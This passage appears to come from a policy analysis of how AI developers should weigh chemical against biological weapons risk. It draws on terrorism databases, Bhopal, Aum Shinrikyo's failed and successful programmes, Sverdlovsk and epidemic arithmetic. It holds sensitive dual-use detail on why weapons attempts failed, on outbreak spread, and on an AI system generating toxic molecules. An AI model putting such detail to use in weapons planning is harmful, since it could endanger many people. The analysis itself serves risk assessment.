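START's other database, the Global Terrorism Database, goes back to 1970 and relies on media reports. Its totals depend heavily on what researchers decide to count:

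- Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021), in *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, counted 347 chemical attacks from 1970 to 2018, with 921 deaths and 13,361 injuries. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack alone accounted for 5,500 of the injuries.
- Tin and Ciottone (2022), in *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events*, added a year but included only attacks in which a chemical was the primary weapon. They found 292 attacks, 284 deaths and 13,267 injuries.

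The stricter rule removed more than two-thirds of the deaths but almost none of the injuries, probably because the wider count includes attacks in which bombs or guns caused many of the deaths.

A third analysis of the same database gives more alarming figures. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) found an average of seven deaths per incident, and 224 per nerve-agent incident. But nerve agents made up only 2.1 percent of the 292 incidents, or about six, which implies roughly 1,350 deaths. The Tokyo attack killed little more than a dozen people, and Ghouta is the most likely source of the rest. The database is supposed to exclude state terrorism, so if it includes Ghouta, an attack widely blamed on a government is inflating the average for terrorists. Without the nerve-agent incidents, the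 average falls to two or three deaths.

| Attacks | Attacker | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, April 22, 1915 (Simon Jones; Fitzgerald) | State | 800 to 1,400 | About 5,000 |
| First World War, all gas attacks (Simon Jones; Fitzgerald) | States | 18,000 to 90,000 | 500,000 to 1.3 million |
| Iraqi Kurdistan, including Halabja, 1988 (SGR) | State | About 5,000 | No figure |
| Ghouta, 2013 (SGR) | State (Syria denied it) | 400 to 1,400 | 3,600 |
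| 347 chemical attacks, 1970–2018 (Tin and colleagues) | Non-state | 921 | 14,282 |
| 284 CBRN attacks, 1990–2024 (Binder) | Non-state | At least 546 | At least 6,391 |

The frequency of chemical attacks has varied much more than their deadliness would suggest. In *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (2020), DeLuca, Chai and colleagues found an average of 6 attacks a year from 1970 to 2011 and almost 25 a year from 2011 to 2017, during the wars in Syria and Iraq. The number then fell sharply, from 32 incidents in 2016 to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021, according to Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (2025).

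At least 43 percent of the attacks in START's newer database took place during an insurgency. Binder thinks researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists, because insurgents often have more money and safer places to work. He also sees their chemical attacks becoming more sophisticated over the past 40 years. So the low death toll may partly reflect who has tried so far, and a group that held territory for long enough might kill more people than the average attacker has. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, expect small attacks to remain the most common, but they think the potential for a true mass-casualty attack will persist and might grow as new technology makes weapons easier to acquire.

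The evidence on plots supports the claim that repetition is difficult. More than half of the events in the newer database, 309 of 593, never reached an attempted attack. Plotters are known to have given up in 32 cases, and in 12 of those they switched to conventional weapons. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped.

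Criminals with no political motive deserve more attention in this debate. Binder describes a START list of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, that caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. He also found 12 people since 1932 who acted from criminal motives and whose plots killed five or more victims each, 203 in total. Only one of the 12 was known to have an advanced education. These figures include some biological agents, mainly toxins. Attacks of this size evidently don't require much expertise, so an AI model's expertise may add little to them. But that also makes anything that leads more people to try a concern.

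### Molecules designed by AI

The same quantity of a more toxic agent could, in principle, kill more people. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported that an AI system for drug discovery had generated, in less than six hours, about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity. These included known nerve agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. They published the result as a warning to their field and did not make any of the molecules.

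The usual reply is that a design is not a weapon. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and even if it is right, somebody still has to solve problems that the software's list did not: how to make the substance, produce enough of it, keep it from breaking down and get it to the victims without being killed by it first.

The history of chemical weapons mostly supports this reply. In 1916, after tests on cats, Britain rejected mustard gas because it wasn't lethal enough, yet Simon Jones calls it the most effective chemical agent of the war. Toxicity in the laboratory was a poor guide to effects on the battlefield. Terrorists haven't moved towards the most toxic agents either. DeLuca and colleagues found that nerve agents fell from 9.3 percent of chemical attacks before September 11, 2001 to 1.2 percent afterwards, while the share of choking agents, chiefly chlorine, rose from 7 to 48 percent.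 Nerve agents had been known for decades by then, so a shortage of toxic designs can't have held these attackers back.

Binder's evidence covers two years after the 2022 result. All the attacks that START recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia, and Binder attributes none of them to a newly designed agent in his summary. He also concludes that violent non-state groups generally lack significant skill in chemistry or biology. But two years is a short time, and a state programme that tested such designs would be unlikely to appear in the START database.

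The reply is weaker against skilled attackers. A chemist with a good laboratory might struggle to invent a new agent but have much less trouble making one, so a design tool could be a real help. A new molecule might also be missing from the lists that customs officers and chemical suppliers check, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover it. OpenAI's reliance on biology tests could lead it to miss a specialised chemical model of this kind.

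### Bhopal and the height of the ceiling

Most people think the worst chemical disaster in history was an industrial accident. On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through crowded neighbourhoods while people slept. Hundreds of thousands were exposed. The official death toll is in the low thousands, but estimates that include later deaths from injuries are well above 10,000. Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, has maintained that a worker sabotaged it, while critics blame poor design and maintenance.

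Bhopal is the strongest evidence that bounded harm can still be large. Consistent with the bounded-harm argument, the gas killed no one in the next city, and a second such disaster would have needed another plant full of chemicals. But a single release on one night probably killed more people than all the non-state chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database combined. Bhopal and Halabja both easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a developer cannot drop chemical weapons from its framework just because chemicals do not spread from person to person.

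Bhopal also undermines the argument that the amount of material an attacker can get limits the death toll. An attacker who has to make or buy a poison will have only a small quantity, which limits the deaths from each attack. An industrial plant already stores large quantities, sometimes close to where many people live. Insiders are a particular concern. Binder notes that they played a part in a relatively large share of the criminal cases, including that of a Hawaiian gang whose business interests included a fumigation company, and which released a fumigation chemical in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017.

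But it's doubtful that a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry would help someone much in causing another Bhopal. The attacker would mainly need access to the plant and a way past its safety systems. A company could reduce the danger by storing less of the chemical, moving it away from houses, or improving guards and inspections. If AI helped an attacker get in through the plant's computers, a developer's rules for cyberattacks would apply. The possible death toll is large enough to justify a strong defence, but refusing chemistry questions would do little to prevent this kind of attack.

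Even if a chemical attack can kill at most thousands of people, safeguards against it can require stronger evidence than safeguards against a pandemic, because greater potential harm justifies acting on a smaller suspicion. Suppose a chemical attack on the scale of Halabja would kill 5,000 people and a pandemic would kill a million, a modest figure next to the "millions" in OpenAI's own example. If safeguards cost the same in both fields and would prevent all of the deaths, a developer that acts on a 0.1 percent suspicion for the pandemic would wait for a 20 percent suspicion for the chemical attack. If one model could lead to many chemical attacks, the 20 percent threshold falls in proportion, reaching 0.1 percent at 200 attacks.

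## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes compared

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to build both chemical and biological weapons between 1990 and 1995, under one leader and with one pool of money. Its case allows a nearly direct comparison of the two kinds of weapon, which records of attacks by many different groups cannot provide. Its nerve agents killed more than 20 people and injured thousands, while its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone.

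*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of the biological programme. The report, first published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is based on interviews with senior members in prison, some of them awaiting execution. The interviews began in 2008, at least 13 years after the events. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had caused casualties. One of the report's ten main observations, which Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, is that even a look back at these programmes is full of gaps.

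### What the sect tried

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in the mid-1980s as a yoga school. In 1990 he and his followers ran for parliament and lost badly. Bleek writes that the sect then stopped preparing to survive an apocalypse and began trying to cause one. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that one of the sect's leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion.

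The biological work began with botulinum toxin. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed to be the toxin near parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and three other sites, but nobody fell ill. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid and dismantled both its biological and its chemical facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992 with anthrax, and in the summer of 1993 it released the bacteria from its headquarters in the Kameido district of Tokyo.

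*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the incident. Neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in one day. Sect members refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials kept a sample but did not test it for microbes. Scientists who tested it from 1999 found an anthrax strain that Japanese vets used to vaccinate animals and that rarely harms healthy people. The researchers also telephoned 39 medical facilities serving the area, home to about 7,000 people, and none reported a case of anthrax or an unexplained serious lung illness. The survey relied on doctors' memories of events six years earlier, so it could have missed an isolated case but probably not an outbreak.

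The sect tried botulinum toxin again in 1993. According to Olson, it planned another release in the subway shortly before the sarin attack of March 1995, but the member responsible chose not to load the toxin.

The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it, though it also began badly. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that in March 1994 members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin and contaminated themselves instead. That June they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill three judges who were hearing a land dispute against the sect. The judges survived, but seven residents died and about 500 other people went to hospital. On March 20, 1995, after learning that police were planning raids, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains.

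Counts of the Tokyo victims vary. Olson gives 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment, some for only a few hours. Zanders gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and a newspaper column that Wittes quotes puts the injured at 6,252. Later counts add one death each in Tokyo and Matsumoto, because badly injured survivors died years later. Bleek writes that the sect's attempts to assassinate individuals with agents other than sarin all failed, but Japanese courts convicted members of murdering a man in December 1994 with VX, another nerve agent.

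| | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist's training | Veterinary science, then doctoral studies in virology | Chemistry, at the University of Tsukuba |
| Staff | Leadership group, helped by members who often did not know what they were making | The same arrangement, with about 100 members on the main plant (Danzig and colleagues) |
| Spending | Part of a combined total of millions of dollars (Bleek) | Part of the same total |
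| Duration | 1990 to March 1995, with a break after the 1990 arrests | 1990 to March 1995, with a break after the 1990 arrests |
| Targets before the Tokyo attack (Danzig and colleagues) | 6 | 11 |
| Deaths | None known | 20 to 22 from sarin, 1 from VX |
| Injuries | None known | About 500 in Matsumoto, 3,800 to 6,300 in Tokyo |

The number of biological targets depends on how one counts, since Bleek names six places for the 1990 sprayings alone. On any count, the sect made several serious attempts with biological agents, and all of them failed.

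Whether the Tokyo attack counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold. It would probably fall short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, because Olson counts fewer than 1,000 victims who needed hospital treatment. It would probably meet the threshold in California's SB 53, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Tucker, in *Toxic Terror*, thought that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people. But his earlier paper, *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), argued that only the poor quality of the sarin and the crude method of release had prevented tens of thousands of casualties. A developer who judged chemical risk by Tokyo's death toll would therefore be assuming that the next group will make the same mistakes.

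### Why the results differed

Aum's lead chemist was better suited to his job than its lead biologist. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the work on sarin, was a trained chemist. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses, but the sect asked him to work with bacteria. Olson adds that Aum recruited young scientists and engineers easily but had little success with biologists.

Danzig thought the two fields also demand different kinds of skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) records him saying at the report's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The Tokyo sarin gives this some support. Endo himself made it on Asahara's orders, using what the sect's chemists had already learned, and it was impure but lethal.

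The sect also checked its biological work poorly, or ignored the checks. It tested its supposed botulinum toxin on mice, which showed no ill effects, and sprayed the liquid around Tokyo anyway. A member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not get sick. Bleek thinks both biological agents most likely failed because the sect never had a strain that could do harm.

The two programmes also had other faults in common. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which kept it secret but shut out people with useful skills. The hierarchy gave money and authority to men who were poor judges of technical progress, and some of them exaggerated their results to please Asahara. Both programmes had accidents, one of which put the main chemical plant out of service in the summer of 1994. These shared faults can't explain why only the chemical weapons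 killed.

### Chemistry as the likelier route

Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want to kill large numbers of people. A Fox News story about their report quotes their rule of thumb that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. On this view, AI developers should be at least as careful with chemistry as with biology, because the next attack is more likely to be chemical.

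The rule of thumb underestimates how long a real group takes. Aum was building chemical facilities by the autumn of 1990 and first attacked with sarin in March 1994, three and a half years later. Police pressure and the sect's own disorder caused some of the delay, but other groups will have similar troubles.

Aum's inexperienced chemists made sarin in the 1990s without any AI, so a model may have less to add to a chemical attack, though its contribution could still be significant. The sect's sarin was poor, its plant broke down, and it failed to hire Russian weapons engineers to fix these problems. A capable adviser might have helped with all of this. Chemical attacks are therefore feasible for a determined group, but it is unclear from Aum's example whether AI would mainly produce more such groups or make each one deadlier.

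### Biology as the field that lacked expertise

People who worry most about biology draw the opposite lesson from the same history. If Aum's biological weapons failed because its scientists didn't know enough, AI could supply the missing knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that Endo may not have grasped the difference between the botulinum bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained to him. The paper concedes that Aum's programme failed for other reasons too.

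*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a broader version of the argument, in which similar groups with AI assistance could achieve "far more devastating results". Its example is the Tokyo sarin attack, which shows what Aum could do in chemistry but is little evidence of what stopped it in biology. The abstract held by the US Office of Justice Programs (2000) for a terrorism preparedness study by Amy Smithson and Leslie-Anne Levy also treats the two programmes as one, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It cites the low death toll of the 1995 attack as evidence that biological weapons are hard to use, although sarin is a chemical agent.

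Bleek's account is a better test of the claim about expertise, and it contains evidence both for and against it. He says the biological programme failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. Even with a dangerous strain, the sect would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, it would almost certainly have infected its own members, and it would still have lacked a way to expose many other people.

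Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group must get through four such stages and has an independent 10 percent chance at each. Its chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If a chatbot corrects one misunderstanding and raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent, the overall chance is still only 9 in 10,000. If it instead raises the chance at every stage to 50 percent, the overall chance is 1 in 16. Correcting Endo's confusion would be an improvement of the first kind. The worry about biology therefore depends on a model that can help at every stage, including the practical ones.

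Researchers disagree about whether written advice can do that. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates uplift in knowledge from uplift in what people can do at the bench, and notes that few public studies had measured the second. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports an argument that researchers have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. If Danzig is right about the hands-on feel, a year in a bacteriology laboratory would have helped Endo more than a chatbot would.

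Aum limited its own access to expertise because any new specialist might talk. A chatbot could have eased this problem, even without teaching anyone a manual skill, by letting the sect ask questions without recruiting anybody. The benefit would apply to chemistry as much as to biology. But it would depend on Aum acting on the advice, and leaders who went ahead after the test on mice might have ignored a chatbot's warning that their toxin was worthless.

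### How far one sect can settle the matter

The comparison covers only one programme of each kind, and the difference in results may be due to the skills of two men. With an experienced bacteriologist in Endo's place, the biological programme might have gone further, though Bleek's list of obstacles suggests that it would still have struggled. The case is decent evidence that biological weapons were hard for Aum, but weaker evidence of how much harder they are than chemical weapons in general.

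Aum was also unusually rich, but its wealth mattered less than the skill of the people who spent it. A US Senate inquiry, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, described its funds as relatively unlimited. Most groups could not afford a chemical plant, but Aum's main plant was out of service when the sect attacked Tokyo, so its worst attack did not depend on its largest investment. The money it spent on biology produced large quantities of useless liquid.

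Lenient policing gave the sect time to work on its weapons. No Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, and according to the Senate inquiry no US agency had considered Aum dangerous before the subway attack. A proper search of the Kameido building in July 1993 might have prevented both the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks. Danzig and colleagues found that even this lax enforcement disrupted the weapons work whenever the sect feared a raid. Stricter policing would presumably hinder biological weapons more than chemical ones, since by their rule of thumb biological weapons take longer to develop.

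Danzig thought that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology had since raised the risk from small groups, but predictions of this kind have a poor record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after the Tokyo attack, senior American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years. START's count of 546 known deaths over 34 years includes Aum's victims.

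Aum also never released a disease that spreads easily between people. In 1993 Asahara took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire, supposedly on a medical mission, hoping to learn about Ebola and bring back samples, but Olson lists no attempt to release it. The sect's biological failures involved two agents that would have harmed only the people they reached. A contagious agent would have presented many of the same difficulties, but the sect would have had to overcome them only once.

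## Why contagion sets some biological weapons apart

A contagious disease avoids the limits on a chemical attack only if it spreads well enough. If its reproduction number, R, is below 1, an outbreak only somewhat enlarges the original attack. If R is above 1, the size of the release hardly matters, and only immunity, changes in behaviour or a shortage of people left to infect will stop the outbreak.

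### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose an attack infects n people, and each infected person infects R others on average. The next generation has nR cases, the one after that has nR², and so on. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the total number of cases is n/(1 − R). *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* derives this formula for animal diseases that sometimes infect people.

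With 100 first infections and an R of 0, the total is 100. With an R of 0.5, it is 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which adds up to 200. With an R of 0.9, it is 1,000. When R is below 1, the chain of infections always dies out, but the total rises steeply as R approaches 1.

R, the average number of people each case infects, depends on the population as well as the germ. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* lists monkeypox among the diseases whose chains of human infection die out, but in 2022 the disease spread from person to person in dozens of countries.

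An outbreak with R above 1 can still die out by chance while it is small. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability as 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of first cases. If R is 2, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out half the time, and one that starts with five cases dies out about 3 percent of the time. With 100 first cases, the probability is practically zero.

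If the outbreak takes off and nobody responds, the share of the population that it eventually infects, z, solves the equation z = 1 − exp(−Rz). *Flow Redirection for Epidemic Reaction-DIffusion Control* (2022) credits this result to Kermack and McKendrick, who published it in 1927. The equation is easiest to understand by looking at the people who escape infection, as *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) does. Over the whole outbreak, each person faces Rz potentially infectious contacts on average, and if these fall at random, the chance of avoiding all of them is exp(−Rz). That chance must equal the share of people who escape, 1 − z. If R is 2, for example, about 80 percent of people are infected and 20 percent escape, because exp(−2 × 0.8) is about 0.2.

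The table applies both formulas to a city of one million people with no immunity and 100 first infections.

| R | Total infected with no response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | About 580,000 |
| 2 | About 800,000 |
| 3 | About 940,000 |

The number of first infections greatly affects the total only in the top half of the table. Ten times as many would raise the total from 200 to 2,000 if R is 0.5. If R is 2, the total would still be about 800,000, but the outbreak would reach it sooner. The bounded-harm argument therefore fails for a disease with R above 1.

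The second formula is a simplification. According to *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018), its assumptions include that everyone is equally susceptible and that each transmission reaches a random member of the population. People mostly meet their families, colleagues and neighbours, and some meet far more people than others, so the true share infected is usually lower. The 1918 influenza provides a rough check. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* found a median R of 1.80 across published estimates for that pandemic, and with that value the formula would imply that 73 percent of people caught it. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, researchers believe it infected more than half the world's population.

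### What behaviour, immunity and vaccines change

R falls when people meet fewer others or when some of the people they meet are immune. If everyone halved their contacts, an R of 2 would drop to 1 and the outbreak would stop growing. But if contacts returned to normal while most people were still susceptible, growth would resume.

Vaccines have a more lasting effect. If 60 percent of people receive a vaccine that blocks 90 percent of infections, R falls from 2 to 2 × (1 − 0.54), or 0.92, and 100 first infections lead to 1,250 cases instead of 800,000. Even a programme too small to push R below 1 prevents many infections. *Optimal vaccination at high reproductive numbers* (2022) extends the second formula to partly vaccinated populations. Under the extended formula, giving the same vaccine to only 40 percent of people cuts the share infected from 80 percent to about 28 percent.

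Preventing one infection also prevents the later infections it would have caused. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* simulated an outbreak among 50 people with an R of 1.5, in which one person could have prevented four later infections by isolating. A gas mask protects only the person who wears it. Contagion therefore increases both the harm from a late response and the benefit of an early one.

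An early response contained a 2004 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes how a graduate student at a Beijing virology institute caught it. She infected her mother, who was caring for her and died, and a nurse, who passed it to five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people, and the outbreak ended with 11 known cases, three of which were separate infections at the same institute. Infections without symptoms were rare in the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which made cases easier to find. COVID-19 was harder to contain because many people spread it before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill.

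### How many people pandemics have killed

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza have risen over time, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. Researchers in the 1920s put the total at about 21.5 million. A 1991 recalculation gave 24.7 to 39.3 million, and a 2002 estimate gave about 50 million, with an upper limit of 100 million. Most recent estimates fall between 40 and 50 million. Most victims died within four months in the autumn of 1918.

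Countries have reported over 7.1 million COVID-19 deaths, according to *All-Cause Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. This count is certainly too low. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that countries differed in how much they tested and how they recorded causes of death. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.91 million for 2020 and 2021, as quoted in *Force majeure impact on citizen science*. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* gives 5.89 million for 2020 and 9.97 million for 2021, or about 15.9 million together. Excess deaths include those caused by disruption to hospitals or livelihoods as well as those caused directly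 by the virus.

Even the higher estimate of deaths from all the gas attacks of the First World War, 90,000, is less than a hundredth of WHO's figure for two years of COVID-19. The comparison shows only how much harm a contagious disease can do. The 1918 influenza was a natural disease, and nobody has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, let alone from an attacker. Dhawan and colleagues report that WHO's advisory group considers natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but could not rule out a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it had requested.

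### Anthrax without contagion

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to a military microbiology facility in the south of the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers relied on a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, along with gravestones, doctors' notes and interviews with relatives.

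The researchers documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and 60 of those 66 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died in six villages further along the same line. The wind blew in that direction throughout the day on April 2, but seldom for the rest of the month. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had caught anthrax from another person.

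When R is 0, the only cases are the people infected by the original release. At a ceramics factory in the strip, about 1 to 2 percent of the daytime workers fell ill. People elsewhere in the city were safe, even though they did not know anything had happened.

The true toll may have been higher. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths and a claim in one article of up to a thousand. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that the toll could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. This looks too high, because even if everyone in Sverdlovsk had faced the same risk as the factory workers, 12,000 to 24,000 people would have fallen ill, and a narrow plume could not have covered the whole city. People closer to the facility would have faced a greater risk, though,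 and thousands of deaths seem possible.

The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States caused much less harm. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* gives 22 confirmed or suspected cases by early November of that year and five deaths. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) describes a mail centre that had handled at least four of the envelopes. Investigators found anthrax in 57 of 137 samples from the building and in single samples from 5 of 50 local post offices. The letters passed through the centre on two days, yet only 1.2 percent of the 170 employees present on the second day became ill. Contaminated mail could infect people who never saw the original letters, but the patients infected nobody.

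Anthrax does differ from a chemical weapon such as chlorine in that victims take days or weeks to fall ill, which gives health workers more time to respond. Some Sverdlovsk patients developed symptoms more than five weeks after the release, and health workers had time to give antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinate about 80 percent of 59,000 eligible people.

A disease can make many people ill without spreading between them. In 2019, contaminated waste gas from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, spread brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people normally catch from livestock. Dhawan and colleagues report that local health officials counted 10,528 cases and no deaths, but note that official data are limited. As in Bhopal, a large industrial source near many people caused great harm without contagion.

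### Where the dividing line runs

Only some biological weapons, such as smallpox and pandemic influenza, therefore cause harm that spreads on its own. The harm from anthrax, botulinum toxin and ricin is bounded, like that from sarin. Diseases with an R between 0 and 1 are closer to chemical weapons in this respect, but their R could rise above 1 if people lost immunity or the germ changed.

Some diseases also spread well without passing directly from person to person. Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes carry between horses and people, caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths in Venezuela and Colombia in 1995. Dhawan and colleagues report that many investigators suspect a laboratory escape, although later findings raised some doubts. Healthcare workers who treated patients did not catch it. The outbreak covered a far larger area than any cloud of anthrax spores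 would have, even though a classification based on contact between people would group the two diseases together.

OpenAI's High threshold doesn't separate contagious agents from non-contagious ones, since it covers any known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold comes closer to doing so, because an attack on the scale of COVID-19 would almost certainly require a contagious agent. A developer could go further and apply the more lenient rule for chemical weapons to toxins and non-contagious germs. That would be fairly easy for toxins but difficult for living germs, because the same basic microbiology applies whether or not they are contagious, and a question about growing bacteria often doesn't reveal which bacteria the person intends to grow. Safeguards against help with contagious diseases would probably have to cover much of the help with anthrax too, so anthrax may deserve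 stricter treatment than its own death toll would justify.

### Could only a contagious weapon threaten civilisation?

The argument that contagion is a special danger predates the current AI companies. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about technologies that can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote. He also argued that nuclear weapons had at least required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas engineered organisms might require only knowledge.

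A chemical attack that killed everyone in one city would leave other cities able to send help and rebuild. To threaten every city, an attacker would have to reach them all, and a small group could do that only with a weapon that spreads by itself. Nuclear war could also cause destruction on that scale, but only a state could start one. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that advanced biotechnology may soon make it possible to create pandemics that kill more than half of the world's population.

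The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known version of this case in his book *The Precipice* and in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe over the next century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics.

A disease could spread everywhere without ending civilisation, however. Ord acknowledges that the bubonic plagues killed between 25 and 50 percent of people in the affected regions, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. The native peoples of the Americas suffered the worst losses on record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite the Western Abenaki, who lost 98 percent of their population after contact with European diseases. But several diseases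 often arrived together, among people with no immunity to any of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also acknowledge that no existing disease combines the highest levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment. The claim about civilisation therefore depends on somebody creating a disease worse than any that exists.

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, argues that Ord never shows how anybody would do that. According to Ord, the Soviet programme employed about 9,000 scientists, yet Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that they "really didn't get that far". Thorstad also points out that public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. These are strong objections to the figure of 1 in 30, but they do much less to undermine a stricter bar for contagious diseases. A developer could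 want that bar without believing that a disease could cause human extinction, since a natural influenza with an R below 2 killed tens of millions of people.

### Bioterrorism has killed few people

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 assessment that lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. The crimes caused one death, and the anthrax letters were the only terrorist incident that killed anyone. Thorstad quotes researchers who expect any future attack to use a poor strain and a crude method of release, and to cause far fewer casualties than the usual scenarios assume.

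Their prediction fits Aum Shinrikyo well. But the most prominent attacks in this record used anthrax, which isn't contagious, so they are weak evidence of what a contagious disease would do. If a crude release of anthrax reaches fewer people, the harm falls roughly in proportion, whereas a disease with R above 1 could still spread widely from a few infections. Contagion would not make a harmless strain dangerous, though, and finding or making a dangerous one may be the hardest part.

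Wartime Japan's attacks on Chinese towns with plague and other diseases are a better test. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report an average of 330 casualties per attack, but one attack started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of the attacks were therefore no worse than a large chemical attack, though that outbreak killed more people than the chemical attacks on Halabja and Ghouta combined. Because a state with an army carried them out, the attacks are better evidence of what a contagious weapon can do than of who could make one.

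### Contagion rebounds on the attacker

An attacker cannot control who catches a contagious disease. If R is 2 and nobody responds, the attacker's family, supporters and country face the same 80 percent chance of infection as everyone else. This probably deters many groups that might use chlorine, such as insurgents who want to govern the territory they are fighting over and criminals who want to live to spend their money.

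An attacker's fear of contagion would be mostly for other people, because the attacker's own risk could be quite small. If the disease killed 2 percent of those it infected, the attacker would have a 1.6 percent chance of dying from it, which would not deter somebody willing to carry out a suicide bombing. A sect with 10,000 members, about as many as Aum had in Japan, would lose about 160.

Some attackers might welcome a disease that spreads back to their own side. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name two groups that wanted to destroy most or all of humanity to protect nature, the Gaia Liberation Front and R.I.S.E. They put Aum in the same category, but Thorstad denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. Whatever its aims, Aum's leader travelled to Zaire in the hope of obtaining Ebola, so the risk of infecting his own followers evidently did not deter him. The risk has not always deterred states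 either. Ord reports that the Soviet Union stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox.

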